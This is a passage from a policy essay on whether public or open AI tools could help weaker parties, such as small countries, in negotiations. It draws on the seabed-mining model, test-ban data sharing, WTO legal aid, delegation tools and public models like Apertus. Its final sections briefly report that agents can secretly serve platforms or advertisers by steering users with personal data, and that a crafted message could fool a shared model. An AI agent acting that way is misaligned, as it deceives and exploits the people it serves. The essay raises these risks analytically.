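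Developing countries had reasons to distrust the model. The American government had paid for it and had already used it to study the effects of different payments, and some of its builders had joined the American delegation. So in late 1978 the MIT team presented it at an all-day Saturday workshop, which a group of church organisations hosted away from UN premises. Delegates could ask anything. Representatives of European mining companies criticised the model, partly because they disliked having an independent source of information about their business. According to Antrim, the companies' objections and the team's replies helped persuade developing countries that the model was not biased against them.

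At the same workshop, Jens Evensen, a Norwegian ambassador whom developing countries respected, asked the team to evaluate his proposal. When he heard the results, he said he would use them to revise the proposal. After that, other delegations accepted the model as a tool for the talks.

They could also check how the model worked. The team had published a report on its structure and assumptions, and outside experts had reviewed it. Most of the cost estimates came from equipment already used elsewhere, such as in offshore oil production. Earlier estimates from companies and American agencies had been totals that outsiders couldn't break down. Any delegation could ask the team to test a proposal or change an assumption. Tommy Koh of Singapore, who chaired the negotiations on payments, had his staff test scores of possible compromises on a small version that ran on an Apple II computer. Members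 of the American delegation maintained that version, but the United States agreed that only Koh's group would see the results.

The two sides could use the model to design payments that rose with profits, so they did not have to agree on how large those profits would be. Suppose developing countries think there is an 80% chance that mining will do well, while companies think the chance is 20%. They would disagree over a flat payment of 100. If companies instead pay 150 when mining does well and 40 when it does badly, developing countries expect to receive 128 and companies expect to pay 62. Both prefer this to the flat payment. The AI models in the car-sale experiment failed to find this kind of exchange even when they had information about what the other side wanted.

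Under the final terms, companies would first pay a 2% royalty on metal sales and between 35% and 50% of their income from mining, depending on how profitable it was. Once they had recovered their investment with interest, the royalty would rise to 4% and the share of income to between 40% and 70%. Delaying the higher rates suited both sides, since companies cared most about their early income and developing countries about the total. In one of the weaker scenarios MIT tested, a project would pay the authority $429 million over its lifetime, and its return would fall from 9.8% to 8.6%. In the strongest, it would pay nearly $2 billion, and its return would fall from 26.6% to 23.9%.

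Most of the people who tell this story took part in it, including J. D. Nyhart, who led the MIT team, and James Sebenius, who worked on the talks at the American commerce department and was among the first to see that the model could help. Koh also deserves some credit, because he had been teaching the negotiators about mining economics before they had the model. The better evidence is that when a new American government later reviewed the whole treaty and listed the changes it wanted, it left the payment terms alone, and developing countries did not try to reopen them either.

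The model did not settle the rest of the bargain. The United States rejected the treaty in 1982 because of other rules on seabed mining, and a 1994 agreement dropped the detailed payment terms before any company had used them. *The computer as mediator* (Sebenius, 1982) compared four negotiations that used models and found a similar limit. A model that seems independent and credible can help negotiators find deals that benefit both sides and change their position without appearing to give in to an opponent, but it may be irrelevant when their basic values conflict.

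Some negotiators also resented it. Paul Engo of Cameroon, who chaired the conference's committee on seabed matters, complained in 1978 that models built on invented data were turning delegates into "mere spectators". In *The Elements of Negotiation Management*, Nyhart and Samarasan (1987) proposed that negotiators build simple models together, so that they would understand the assumptions and feel the model was theirs. Nyhart and Samarasan feared that each side would otherwise bring its own computer results and use them to confuse or bully the other. Their MIT project also developed ONDINE, a program that received both sides' limits confidentially and looked for a possible deal, much like the mediator in Forethought's sketches. Nyhart and Samarasan expected that users might try to manipulate the program.

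MIT is still modelling seabed mining, and governments are still arguing about the assumptions. A brief from the International Seabed Authority (2022) cites an MIT comparison of four economic models. DSM Observer's *Negotiations continue over the Financial Model* (2020) reported complaints that MIT's model assumed cobalt and nickel prices well above prices at the time, although some contractors expected more than half their revenue from these two metals. When MIT presented later work, some delegates called it theoretical and wanted it to include environmental costs, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2023). Letting people inspect a model can therefore fail to settle an argument, because they may find more to dispute.

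### Shared test-ban data and a satellite agency that never existed

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. A test shakes the ground and may release radioactive gas, but few countries could afford to watch for these signs around the world, so the treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, runs a shared monitoring network. According to the CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, all member states receive the time, place, depth and magnitude of a suspected test within hours, and further analysis and any evidence of radioactivity later.

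*Putting the CTBT into practice* explains that states can also obtain the raw data from the monitoring stations, so they don't have to rely on the organisation's own analysis. The organisation does not rule on whether an event was a nuclear test, so each government needs people who can interpret the data and has to decide for itself. Since 2022, CTBTO's *National Data Centres-for-All Initiative* has offered training and support to all signatories, and equipment to poorer ones. Some states with access still don't use the data, just as some players ignored their AI advisers. Many developing countries have more urgent concerns than nuclear tests, so the organisation also advertises other uses of the data, such as tsunami warnings.

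The strongest states still know more because they have their own sensors, satellites and spies, and the treaty lets them use what they learn without sharing it. In 2019, for example, the head of American military intelligence said that Russia was probably not keeping to the ban on even the smallest nuclear explosions, but the United States did not publish its evidence. A country that relied on the shared network could not check the claim, because such explosions may be too small for the network to detect. Access to evidence is much more equal for larger tests. If a great power falsely accused a rival of a large test, dozens of governments could look at the same recordings.

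In 1978, France proposed a more ambitious kind of sharing through an International Satellite Monitoring Agency, which would photograph military activity from space and help all countries check arms agreements and watch crises. UN experts concluded that this was technically possible and suggested building the agency in three stages. It would begin with a centre for analysing pictures from other countries' satellites, then add ground stations to receive them directly, and finally launch its own satellites. But the United States and the Soviet Union, which had by far the best spy satellites, would not support the plan, and the agency was never set up.

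The superpowers probably objected to shared satellite pictures because they had more to lose from them than from the test-ban network. The pictures would have shown everyone their bases and weakened an advantage that they had almost to themselves. Earthquake recordings show little about a country apart from earthquakes and explosions, and many countries could already make them. The seabed model was also easier to share, because the United States gave up little by sharing a calculation about mines that did not exist, and it badly wanted a treaty that nearly every country would join.

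France later did some of what the superpowers had refused to do. It launched its SPOT satellite in 1986 and sold the pictures commercially, though they were much less detailed than those from spy satellites. A small country could then get an image of a neighbour's airfield without a great power's permission, but it had to pay for the image and find someone to interpret it.

### Lawyers for countries that cannot afford them

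A shared model or monitoring network needs the cooperation of strong states, but a lawyer works for one side and does not need the other side's approval. The World Trade Organization (WTO) is a good place to study the effect of legal help, because members can bring formal complaints against others that break the trade rules. Suppose a case costs $1 million and has a 50% chance of success. Bringing it makes sense only if a win would be worth more than $2 million, which rules out many small exporters' complaints. If a subsidy cuts the cost to $200,000, a win needs to be worth only $400,000.

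Busch, Reinhardt and Shaffer (2009) surveyed all WTO members about their legal staff, how they organised their trade officials, and their experience with disputes. They combined the answers into an index of legal capacity, which did not correlate strongly with the rough measures other researchers had used. *Legal Capacity and Dispute Settlement* (Busch, 2007) reports that when delegations were asked why the largest members have an advantage in disputes, 88% mentioned legal capacity and 48% mentioned market power. People who handle legal disputes may overestimate the importance of lawyers, so evidence about what countries do is more useful than these opinions.

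*Does Legal Capacity Matter* (Busch, Reinhardt and Shaffer, 2008) examines 1,321 antidumping investigations, in which a government considers taxing imports that it thinks foreign firms are selling at unfairly low prices. Countries with more legal capacity were more likely to challenge these cases at the WTO, and their firms were less likely to be investigated. This suggests that lawyers can help without going to court, because other countries avoid targeting those that can challenge them. A credible threat to sue improves a country's outside option. The study cannot prove that lawyers caused the difference, since countries with good lawyers tend to have other advantages too.

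Researchers disagree about how much power matters in addition to legal capacity. Bown (2005) studied which countries joined disputes that affected their exports between 1995 and 2000, and found that legal capacity, the value of the exports and a country's ability to retaliate all mattered. Guzman and Simmons tested two explanations for which countries poor countries complain about. Poor countries that feared retaliation would avoid powerful opponents, while those that lacked money and staff would save their few complaints for rich countries, where a win is worth most. The evidence supported only the second explanation. The two studies' results are compatible, because a country that can't retaliate may have less to gain from any dispute, whoever the opponent is.

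The Advisory Centre on WTO Law (ACWL), which opened in Geneva in 2001, tries to fill this gap. It is independent of the WTO and relies heavily on funding from rich governments. It gives developing countries legal advice and represents them in disputes at reduced rates. ACWL says it has helped in 74 disputes, about a fifth of all WTO disputes since it opened. In 2025 it worked on four continuing disputes, received one new request, and answered 16 training requests from individual countries. The year before, it reported that it had trained 66 lawyers from developing countries through temporary placements at the centre.

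Those figures show that countries use the service, but not how many disputes would have gone ahead anyway or whether the centre's clients got better results than they would have with other lawyers. Still, governments have kept coming back for more than 20 years, and no public AI negotiator has a comparable record yet. The centre also avoids a problem with shared tools, because its lawyers owe their loyalty to the client and a poor country can tell them its weak points without revealing them to the other side.

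Good lawyers are less useful to a weaker state when a stronger opponent can block a final judgment. The WTO's Appellate Body has had no members since 2020 because governments have failed to agree on new ones, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026). Unless the two sides have agreed on a substitute, a country that loses a case can therefore appeal to a body that cannot hear it, and the ruling never becomes binding. Members still began 13 disputes in 2025, up from 10 the year before, so some evidently still find it worthwhile to complain.

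Free help also depends on the provider's budget. A serious cash shortage at the WTO in 2025 affected most of its work, including its training and advice for developing countries. A government that relies on outside help for its negotiating strategy could lose that help partway through the talks.

### AI tools for small delegations

Climate talks have become much harder for small delegations to follow. Between the 2015 and 2024 conferences, the number of participants rose from 30,372 to 54,148, broad agenda items increased by 21% and official documents increased by 27%, according to the magazine UN Today. Since 2024, governments, UN bodies and charities have produced several AI tools to help small delegations.

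Germany's development agency, GIZ, built a tool called NegotiateAI for talks on a global plastics treaty. GIZ's *Negotiate more effectively with AI* explains that some countries send only two people, who have to read documents that other delegations divide among dozens of people. The tool sorts countries' written statements by topic, compares positions, tracks changes in the draft treaty and answers questions in several languages. It also helps a delegation find others with similar views, which may help more than a better argument, because small countries have most influence when they act together.

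NegotiateCOP is a similar tool for climate talks. According to BMZ's *Small delegations, big impact*, three German ministries and GIZ developed it and involved negotiators from Germany and poorer countries in the design. Anyone can use it without registering. UNB reported that one of its developers presented it at the November 2025 climate conference as a prototype that would help "level the playing field".

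The UN has a longer-running tool for trade talks called TINA. A user picks a possible partner, and TINA analyses the trade between the two countries and suggests products on which to seek lower tariffs. GovInsider's *UN's AI tool helps countries win trade deals* quotes a UN official who thought it could be an "equaliser" and said Bangladesh was using it in talks with India. In 2024 the UN's commission for Asia and the Pacific (ESCAP) added Legal TINA, which helps with the wording of agreements. ESCAP (2024) describes it as an AI-powered extension. The UN began expanding TINA's coverage of Africa in 2025, according to ECA (2025). UNCTAD and ESCAP (2026) ran a three-week online course for users in August 2026.

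AGNES, which advises African climate negotiators, launched a tool in 2024 that summarises decisions on agriculture and climate finance. Negotiators from nine African countries used AI to work out shared priorities at a meeting in Bonn in July 2025, according to the World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025). GainForest's *Supporting Youth Negotiators at COPs* describes an assistant called Polly and the staff who taught young negotiators from 14 countries to use it. Most of the negotiators were not native English speakers, and at least one praised the assistant.

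None of these organisations reports a measured effect on what its users won. The evidence consists of descriptions, testimonials and examples of use. The closest experiment is the chip-trading game in which Zhu and colleagues found that an AI adviser barely improved results. The German tools only help people read and compare documents, so they are closer to that adviser than to a delegate. However, a game with 60-second turns is weak evidence about months of preparation.

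Human training has produced more visible results. IIED's *Emerging LDC climate negotiators shape international positions* (2025) reports that 13 new negotiators from the least developed countries contributed to UN climate talks in 2024, and that some took formal leading roles on subjects such as carbon markets. This doesn't show that they changed the text of any agreement. But a person who gains a seat on an official body can keep using it after the conference ends, while a delegation with a good summary still needs someone at the talks to use it.

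The plastics talks show that a reading tool can do little about a conflict of interests. The August 2025 session ended without a treaty partly because countries disagreed about whether to limit plastic production, and delegates already knew one another's positions on that. A small island state could have used NegotiateAI to find out exactly which oil producers opposed it, but this would not have given those producers any reason to change their minds. The seabed model was more useful because the two sides disagreed about facts that a calculation could help establish, and because they could trade payments in good years for relief in bad ones.

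Control of the tools is another weakness. Germany runs NegotiateCOP for climate talks in which it also takes part. A delegation's questions can reveal its plans, and although BMZ says the site stores no requests or personal information, users have to take this on trust. GIZ has made NegotiateAI open source, so programmers can inspect its code, but that doesn't make its summaries easy to check. With the MIT model, a delegate could challenge the price of nickel and see how the result changed. But if a language model misreads one country's position among thousands of documents, a delegation of two may never find out, because it would have to read the originals, which is the work it wanted to avoid.

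Large delegations can also use the German tools. NegotiateCOP looks for "red lines" in every country's submissions, including those of the small countries it is meant to help. Some of those countries lack reliable internet and electricity, as The Commonwealth's *Leveraging AI to enhance trade negotiations at the WTO* points out. The tools may still help small delegations most, but only with public documents.

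## Could public or open provision close the gap?

Supporters of "public AI" want governments to provide some AI systems the way they provide roads and libraries, partly for people who could never afford their own. The Public AI Network (2024), which campaigns for this, argues that certain capabilities matter so much for taking part in public life that everyone should have access to them, free or at cost. A reliable public service would also give customers an alternative if private companies raised prices or cut quality. And the public could help choose what developers build, whereas regulation mostly restricts what companies do.

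Governments already provide public AI in very different ways, according to the survey *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025). Some buy access from private companies, which is quick but makes them depend on a few suppliers. Others fund networks of universities. China and the United Arab Emirates work through companies in which the state or its rulers invest. A few governments build and run a public option themselves, which adds competition but needs money and skilled staff for many years.

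Most of these programmes exist to support research and industry, so any help they give weaker negotiators is a side effect. A negotiator can be at a disadvantage because it has no AI agent, a worse one or fewer of them. It may also lack people who can use the agent well, or have less private information to give it. No single proposal for public or open provision deals with all these problems.

### A basic agent for everyone

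Sharp and colleagues call "universal basic agency" a promising idea. It treats an AI agent as what the philosopher John Rawls called a primary good, something people need whatever they want from life. Justice would then require that everyone can use an agent good enough to make a real difference, even if some people have better ones. A legal right to an agent would not be enough for someone who can't afford it or doesn't speak its language. Sharp and colleagues leave open how good the agent must be.

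In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, imagines agents bargaining for their users over everything from traffic to building permits. To protect poorer users, Krier suggests that governments or charities could provide a basic agent, much as public defenders represent people who can't pay a lawyer. Or they could give people vouchers for a private agent of their choice, modeled on Sweden's school vouchers. The vouchers would be generous for matters such as health care, education and democratic decisions, but wouldn't cover a dispute over parking.

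Someone would have to decide which uses deserve a voucher, and Krier dislikes giving officials that power. He therefore also suggests giving people an allowance of computing power to use as they like, perhaps with extra help for legal and democratic purposes.

Experiments suggest that even a mid-tier public agent would protect its users from the worst deals, since Liang and Xu's mid-tier models almost never accepted loss-making contracts. But it would not get users equal terms, especially when they were selling. Sellers lost much more than buyers did by using OpenAI's middle model against its top one.

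Krier expects the cost of basic agents to fall towards zero, and points out that a billionaire's phone is no more powerful than anyone else's. But that is because nobody sells a much better phone, and billionaires can hire better lawyers. Wealth will give little advantage in tasks where extra spending on agents soon stops helping, such as filling in a form or forecasting a single event. It will give more of an advantage when a party can keep improving its position by paying for agents to analyse more proposals.

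A public agent could also make up for some of its users' lack of skill by interviewing them instead of expecting them to write a strategy. But Sharp and colleagues warn that people with few alternatives are likely to depend on their agents most, so they would suffer most when the service failed. A company can have its staff take over if its agent breaks down in the middle of a negotiation.

These proposals are mainly about individuals. A small country would need something different, probably an agent run by an independent international body but required to act in the interests of the country using it. The Advisory Centre on WTO Law already works this way with human lawyers.

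### Computing power, and uses that companies neglect

If everyone were given an agent, rich users could still run a thousand. Public funding for computing power addresses this difference more directly. Suppose a rich party spends $1,000 on computing for a negotiation and a poor one spends $10. If a public fund gives each of them another $90, the rich party's advantage falls from 100 to 1 to about 11 to 1. Giving the $90 only to the poor party would cost half as much and reduce the advantage only slightly further, to 10 to 1.

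If extra computing stops improving results at about $100, the subsidy gives the poor party all the computing it can use. If results keep improving beyond that, the rich party can restore its old advantage by spending another $8,910. In that case, no public fund could outspend a great power or a leading laboratory.

The design of a subsidy can also lower the quality of what users get. India's national AI programme offers researchers and companies more than 18,000 AI chips, according to Sitaraman and Parek. Ten companies own the chips and rent them out at a discount for an initial three years. The programme turns to the lowest bidders first, and critics fear that this rewards companies for supplying chips near the end of their useful lives. Users could have more computing power than before but still be several generations behind.

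Public money may achieve more where companies have little reason to build anything. The Public AI Network wants governments to invest in useful technology that firms neglect because it is unprofitable, legally risky or difficult to coordinate. Tools for diplomacy fit this description. The world has fewer than 200 foreign ministries, many are poor, and all need more secrecy than an ordinary customer. Germany's free tools for climate and plastics talks fill part of this gap.

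Tools for very large groups are even harder to sell, because each member would prefer someone else to pay. Forethought describes a facilitation system for groups of 3 to 300 people. It would interview everyone privately, map where they agree and disagree, and propose a statement or a decision. Members could approve the proposal or complain, and the system would revise it until most found it acceptable. Forethought thinks this is fairly feasible, because language models are good at gathering and summarizing many opinions. It cites the Habermas Machine, a similar 2024 system that participants found useful.

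A public funder could pay to extend such a system from hundreds of people to millions. It could also fund tests of whether the system works, which every developer could then use. For these tests, Forethought suggests games in which a group clearly succeeds or fails.

Organising a group can help weaker parties more than improving each member's agent. Krier imagines a factory that proposes to pollute more. Within moments, the agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition and name a single price for accepting the pollution, so the factory can no longer deal with residents one at a time. But a better agent doesn't change what someone is left with if he refuses a deal. Krier acknowledges that wealth would still affect the result, since a poor farmer may sell the right to clean air cheaply because he needs the money now.

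### Models and software that anyone can copy

A ministry can download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers. No foreign company can then see its questions or cut off its access, so it can safely give the model its embassy reports and negotiating limits. This gives the ministry no new private information, but it lets the model work with what the ministry already has. The Swiss canton of Ticino does this on a small scale. According to the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, or CSCS (2026), it translates sensitive government documents with Apertus, an open model from Swiss public universities, so they don't go to a commercial provider.

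Sharp and colleagues point out that a user with free model weights still needs computers, engineers and people who can fit the model into their work, and richer users have more of all three. To work as an agent, the model also needs extra software and connections to databases and services, whose owners can refuse access or charge for it. Renting a hosted model avoids most of this trouble but makes the user dependent on the host. Sharp and colleagues conclude that neither open nor closed models are inherently fairer.

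According to the Public AI Network, public developers who lack the computers to offer their model as a service have to publish it so that people can use it, and commercial hosts can then earn money by running it while the developers keep asking for grants. A public programme that pays for training a model but not for running it may therefore subsidise private companies.

Open release can also cover the software used with a model. The planning software in *PieArena* helped weaker models much more than it helped GPT-5. If anyone can copy such software, users of cheap models would gain the most, at least when the aim is to find a good deal. The experiment doesn't show whether they would also get a larger share against a stronger model. Cao and colleagues' forecasting procedure helped a large and a small model equally on one set of questions, so publishing it would improve everyone's forecasts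 without closing the gap.

Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, shows how an open tool can benefit people who never use it. According to CSCS, its journalists used Apertus to build a tool that searches years of cantonal parliament transcripts. It traces how politicians' positions have changed and finds contradictions between what they said and what they later did, work that would otherwise take days of reading. The tool is a small version of the one Forethought proposed for analysing public sources. Bajour is also making its tools available to other newsrooms.

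### One set of forecasts for every side

A public body could also publish forecasts and analyses, so that all sides have the same facts whether or not they have an agent. Publishing them for 100 readers costs about the same as for one, but a market may still not provide them. Suppose a set of forecasts costs $20,000 to make and is worth $5,000 to each of 100 countries. No country would pay the full $20,000 by itself, although together the countries would gain $480,000 after the cost.

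Even a crude public estimate can make a deal possible. In Samuelson and Bazerman's example, the buyer knew only that the company was worth between $0 and $100 a share to its owners and would be worth 50% more to the buyer, so it did best to offer nothing. Now suppose a trusted public analyst reports whether the value to the owners is above or below $50. If it is below, the buyer still does best to offer nothing, but if it is above, the buyer does best to offer $100, which every owner accepts. In that case, the owners gain an average of $25 a share and the buyer gains an average of $12.50. Half of the possible sales go ahead, and they produce three-quarters of the possible gains because they involve the more valuable companies.

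A published forecast can also hurt the weaker side if it reveals what that side would accept. For example, a forecast that a small country would accept inspections in return for a minor concession would help its opponent. A powerful opponent might already have worked this out privately, in which case publication would at least warn the small country. But everyone else the country negotiates with would also find out.

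Publishing forecasts can also prevent agreements. In the earlier example, two laboratories are considering a slowdown with a small safety gain. If neither knows which of them would gain a competitive advantage, publishing that information cuts the chance of agreement from 100% to 20%. If the leader alone already knows, publishing it raises the chance from zero to 20%. A public forecaster would do better to publish estimates of the danger from AI, which both laboratories face, than estimates of which laboratory a particular deal favours.

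An incumbent with private information keeps that advantage when forecasts are published, because it can combine them with information from its own sources. Users also need enough skill to interpret the forecasts, and some governments with access to the shared data on nuclear tests don't use it.

The proposals can be compared by the problem that each one deals with:

| Proposal | No agent | Weaker agent | Fewer agents | Unskilled users | Less private information |
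|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic public agent | Solves it | Sets a minimum | Little effect | Helps if it interviews users well | Little effect |
| Subsidised computing | Helps | Helps if the chips and models are good | Helps, up to the budget | No effect | No effect |
| Open models and software | Helps those with computers and engineers | Leaves users some months behind | Depends on their computers | Good software helps | Lets users keep their own secrets |
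| Published forecasts | Partly makes up for it | Gives all sides the same facts | Saves duplicated work | Little effect | No effect |

### What a year of forecasts would cost a small ministry

Good forecasts are already cheap enough that a small foreign ministry would probably spend more on staff than on the forecasts themselves. Suppose the ministry pays FutureSearch's price of $8 a forecast, updates its forecasts on 40 important questions every week, and asks 250 other questions as they come up during the year.

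The ministry takes part in three negotiations, each with eight other parties. In each, it wants to know how every party would respond to each of 25 possible proposals, and what every party would do if nobody proposed anything. That takes 208 forecasts per negotiation, and the ministry repeats the exercise four times as the talks develop. It also employs two analysts, at an assumed $75,000 each, to write precise questions and explain the answers.

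| Expense | Forecasts a year | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 40 questions, updated weekly | 2,080 | $16,640 |
| 250 other questions | 250 | $2,000 |
| Three negotiations | 2,496 | $19,968 |
| Two analysts | – | $150,000 |
| Total | 4,826 | $188,608 |

The analysts account for about 80% of the cost, so even if the price of forecasts fell 13-fold, the total would still be about $153,000. In a country where an analyst costs only $15,000, the forecasts would be more than half of the budget, so a computing subsidy would matter more there. Elsewhere, a subsidy for computing alone would leave most of the cost uncovered.

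The $20,000 for negotiations is the least certain part of this budget, because those forecasts are conditional and earlier AI systems were much worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones. The ministry might reasonably buy the weekly forecasts now and wait for better evidence about the rest.

An international fund could pay for the whole package in 50 small countries for about $9.4 million a year. If the countries followed the same 40 questions and the fund published the answers, the annual cost would fall by about $800,000. Sharing analysts would save far more, but countries on opposite sides of a negotiation could hardly share the people who know their plans. The fund would give small countries much better information than they have today, but a great power could still spend $800,000 on a hundred thousand forecasts, about 20 times as many as one of these ministries would have.

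### What existing programmes provide

Switzerland has gone further than most countries in building a public model. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the national supercomputing centre released the model, Apertus, in 2025 and version 1.5 in July 2026. They publish its training data and code as well as its weights, and anyone may use it commercially. People can also chat with it online through the Public AI Inference Utility, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026).

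Ibrahim (2026) assessed Apertus's first year for the broadcaster Swissinfo in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* People had downloaded the model more than four million times, but a better measure of use is the number of deployments by other organisations, and the team knew of at least 70. Artificialy, a Swiss AI company, often prefers Apertus for translation, especially of sensitive documents. About 40% of the training data is in languages other than English, which could make the model useful to small delegations.

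But Apertus is much weaker at the work a negotiating agent would have to do. Its largest version trails other open-weight models of similar size in mathematics and reasoning, and Artificialy says it also trails them on multi-step tasks. Liip, a digital agency that tested it for answering citizens' questions, found that its answers kept less closely to the available sources than those of commercial models, which would be a serious fault in a tool for reading treaties.

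An Artificialy researcher estimated that the first version of Apertus was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. Nobody seems to have tested Apertus as a negotiator, but a lag of that size could lose its users money. In *TERMS-Bench*, GPT-4o-mini, which was nearly two years old by then and small even for its time, won a far smaller share of the surplus than the newer models.

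Some of the lag is deliberate. Apertus's developers use only data that they can publish and that copyright rules allow, while commercial developers often train on licensed or secret data. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says it "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". The project also has limited resources. Training took several months, more than 4,000 Nvidia chips and over a million Swiss francs' worth of electricity, according to SATW's *Compliant by design*. Switzerland had bought the chips before the American government restricted their export, so another country with enough money might still be unable to repeat the project.

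Current AI, an international partnership, wants to build a complete public alternative to commercial AI. According to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot*, the partnership's first experimental chatbot, which runs on Apertus, took seven weeks to build, and the partnership is trying to raise $2.5 billion over five years. That is a large sum for a public project, but at the rate Anthropic was spending on computing in the third quarter of 2026, it would last a little over three weeks.

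The United States is concentrating on access for researchers. Its National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024 and connected about 900 research teams and educators with computing, data and models in its first two and a half years. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the National Science Foundation has awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run it. The money pays for coordination, a website, training and support, while companies, universities and government agencies supply the computers and models. According to MeriTalk, senators from both parties reintroduced a bill earlier in 2026 to establish the resource formally, because it still had no permanent status.

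NAIRR gives no direct help to a citizen or foreign ministry negotiating a deal, but it could help academics test negotiation tools and publish results that help people choose one. However, when Sitaraman and Parek studied the pilot, most of its resources were donations from private companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Researchers studying whether a laboratory has an unfair advantage may therefore depend on that laboratory's donations.

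CalCompute, California's proposed public computing platform, is still a plan. The California Legislature required a report by 1 January 2027 on what the platform would cost, who would govern it and how people could use it. A consortium of 14 unpaid members is supposed to write the report, but the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, says the consortium cannot form until the legislature provides money.

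Some Californian colleges are setting up their own data centres and designing AI products to rival ChatGPT (Echelman, 2026, *Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers*). The community colleges and the University of California are discussing whether to expand these projects, and they continue to work with commercial providers.

None of these programmes yet offers the public a negotiating agent nearly as good as the best available. A government that wanted to provide one soon would probably have to rent a commercial model, build its own software around it, and use an open-weight model for work too sensitive to send to a supplier.

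### Who would control a public agent?

A government that guarantees access through one provider may make its users dependent on that provider and weaken competition. Sharp and colleagues warn that this could increase inequality. An agent that has spent years learning what a user wants would be especially hard to replace. Vouchers reduce the problem if people can take their agent's record of their preferences with them when they switch providers.

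Krier trusts competition to deal with bad agents, expecting users to abandon any that don't serve them. But users first have to notice that an agent is serving them badly, and in Project Deal those with the weaker model did not seem to notice. A public body that tested agents against one another and published the results would make vouchers work better.

Governments can also design their programmes to avoid dependence on a single supplier. The builders of Dawn, a British public supercomputer, chose Intel's chips over Nvidia's because they worried that Nvidia's software would tie them to its hardware. Intel's software also runs on other companies' chips. Sitaraman and Parek say it is too early to know whether choosing Intel will make Dawn less competitive.

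Political control may be a bigger danger than commercial control. Someone appealing against a benefits decision might be taking advice from an agent funded by the government that made the decision. Officials could quietly make the agent less likely to recommend an appeal, and the user wouldn't know that advice had been withheld. A public defender is also paid by the state, but has a professional duty to the client and can be punished for breaking it. An agent would need an independent operator with a similar duty, and outside testers who could check whether its advice changed when the government was the opponent.

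The Public AI Network points to the BBC as a public institution with its own charter and purpose. Krier admits that no contract can fully bind a ruler, because no higher authority can enforce it. He hopes that automatic audits and public records would make abuse politically damaging. They probably would in a country with independent courts and newspapers, but people in countries without them need protection from the state more.

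Private suppliers can capture public programmes too. Sitaraman and Parek warn that a government that buys everything from a few AI companies may become reluctant to regulate them, and may lose the expertise it needs to judge what it is buying. This is a particular problem for agreements on AI, because the companies that supply the government's AI adviser could also be parties to the agreement.

### Can governments build good software?

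Sharp and colleagues note that governments have a mixed record of providing digital services. One reason is that funding depends on politics. A public agent needs constant updates, and a new government can stop paying for them. Britain cancelled $1.7 billion of computing projects after its 2024 election, then announced new plans to expand its AI capacity a few months later. If a public agent had lost its funding during those months, its users would have had to find another or go without.

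The free tools for climate and plastics talks show that a public agency can produce something useful on a modest scale. But governments don't have to build everything themselves, and the record gives them more reason to avoid training their own frontier models than to avoid paying for access, tests and specialised software. A ministry still needs a few people who understand AI well enough to tell a good product from a bad one.

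### Open tools also help the strong and the malicious

A great power can download the same open model as a small country and run many more copies of it. If it knows that its opponent uses a particular open agent, it can also negotiate with an exact copy thousands of times and learn which offers and arguments work best. The small country can make this harder by keeping the agent's instructions secret and choosing among several models.

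However, openness can sometimes strengthen the weaker side's position. If a buyer's delegate has no authority to pay more than 40, that limit helps the buyer only if the seller believes it. A seller who can inspect the delegate's software and instructions has good reason to believe it, so the buyer wants to reveal the instructions to show that the delegate cannot give way.

Malicious users are a harder problem. Cartels and coup plotters could use open negotiation software too, and a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. If the software ran on a public server instead, the operator could watch for abuse, but could also watch everyone else. Forethought found no good answer to a similar dilemma in its design for a tool that would introduce people with shared interests. If too many people can see the data, governments and companies can use it for surveillance, but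 if nobody can see it, criminals can use the tool to find one another.

Governments can reduce the risk of misuse by choosing what to release. Instructions for preparing a negotiation, tests of forecasting agents and analyses of public documents would help many weaker users and give criminals little they couldn't find elsewhere. Releasing the weights of a very capable model would bring a larger benefit but also a larger danger, much of it unrelated to negotiation. The decision whether to release such a model should therefore depend mainly on what else it can do, such as help with cyberattacks.

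### If everyone relies on one model

A public agent good enough for everyone to use could also give everyone the same wrong advice. Suppose a treaty has a flaw that any one AI adviser would miss 10% of the time. If the two sides use advisers whose mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it 1% of the time. If they use the same model and it makes the same mistake for both, that rises to 10%. Agreement between the two advisers would then be falsely reassuring. An attacker who found a message that fooled the model could use that message against every government relying on the model.

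Different models may make similar mistakes too, because developers train them on much of the same text, so using two models would usually reduce the risk by less than this calculation suggests. A public programme could still pay for several models from different developers, and publish the evidence behind its forecasts so that people could find errors. Getting every forecast from a second system at the same price would add $38,608, or about 20%, to the ministry's budget. The analysts would also have to spend more time investigating when the two systems disagreed, but this would be worthwhile.

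## Could rules for AI agents protect the weaker side?

A weaker party may never have tools as good as its opponent's, but rules could still limit how much it loses. Rules might require agents to act in their users' interests, require a warning when the other side has a stronger agent, block loss-making contracts, or assign the bargaining to a neutral mediator. Most proposals concern shoppers and online platforms, so they fit negotiations between governments less well.

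### Agents that work for someone else

The company that provides an agent may want something different from the person using it. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) expect that most people will by default use "platform agents", which serve the companies that control them. Such an agent could steer a shopper towards the company's own products, using details from years of conversations to persuade them. They would prefer "agent advocates", which act only for the user and run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud. They want governments to support open models and affordable computing power, and to stop platforms from blocking these agents.

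Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms and advertisers whose interests an agent serves without its user's knowledge. Advertising is an obvious source of such influence. According to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), Google already uses the text of AI-generated answers, as well as people's queries, to choose ads. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that users could defeat sponsored recommendations in twelve models with a prompt of about thirty tokens, although harmful sponsored products remained a problem. But users have to suspect a bias before they try to correct it. This problem would be extreme for a small country that rented its AI delegate from the same laboratory it was negotiating with.

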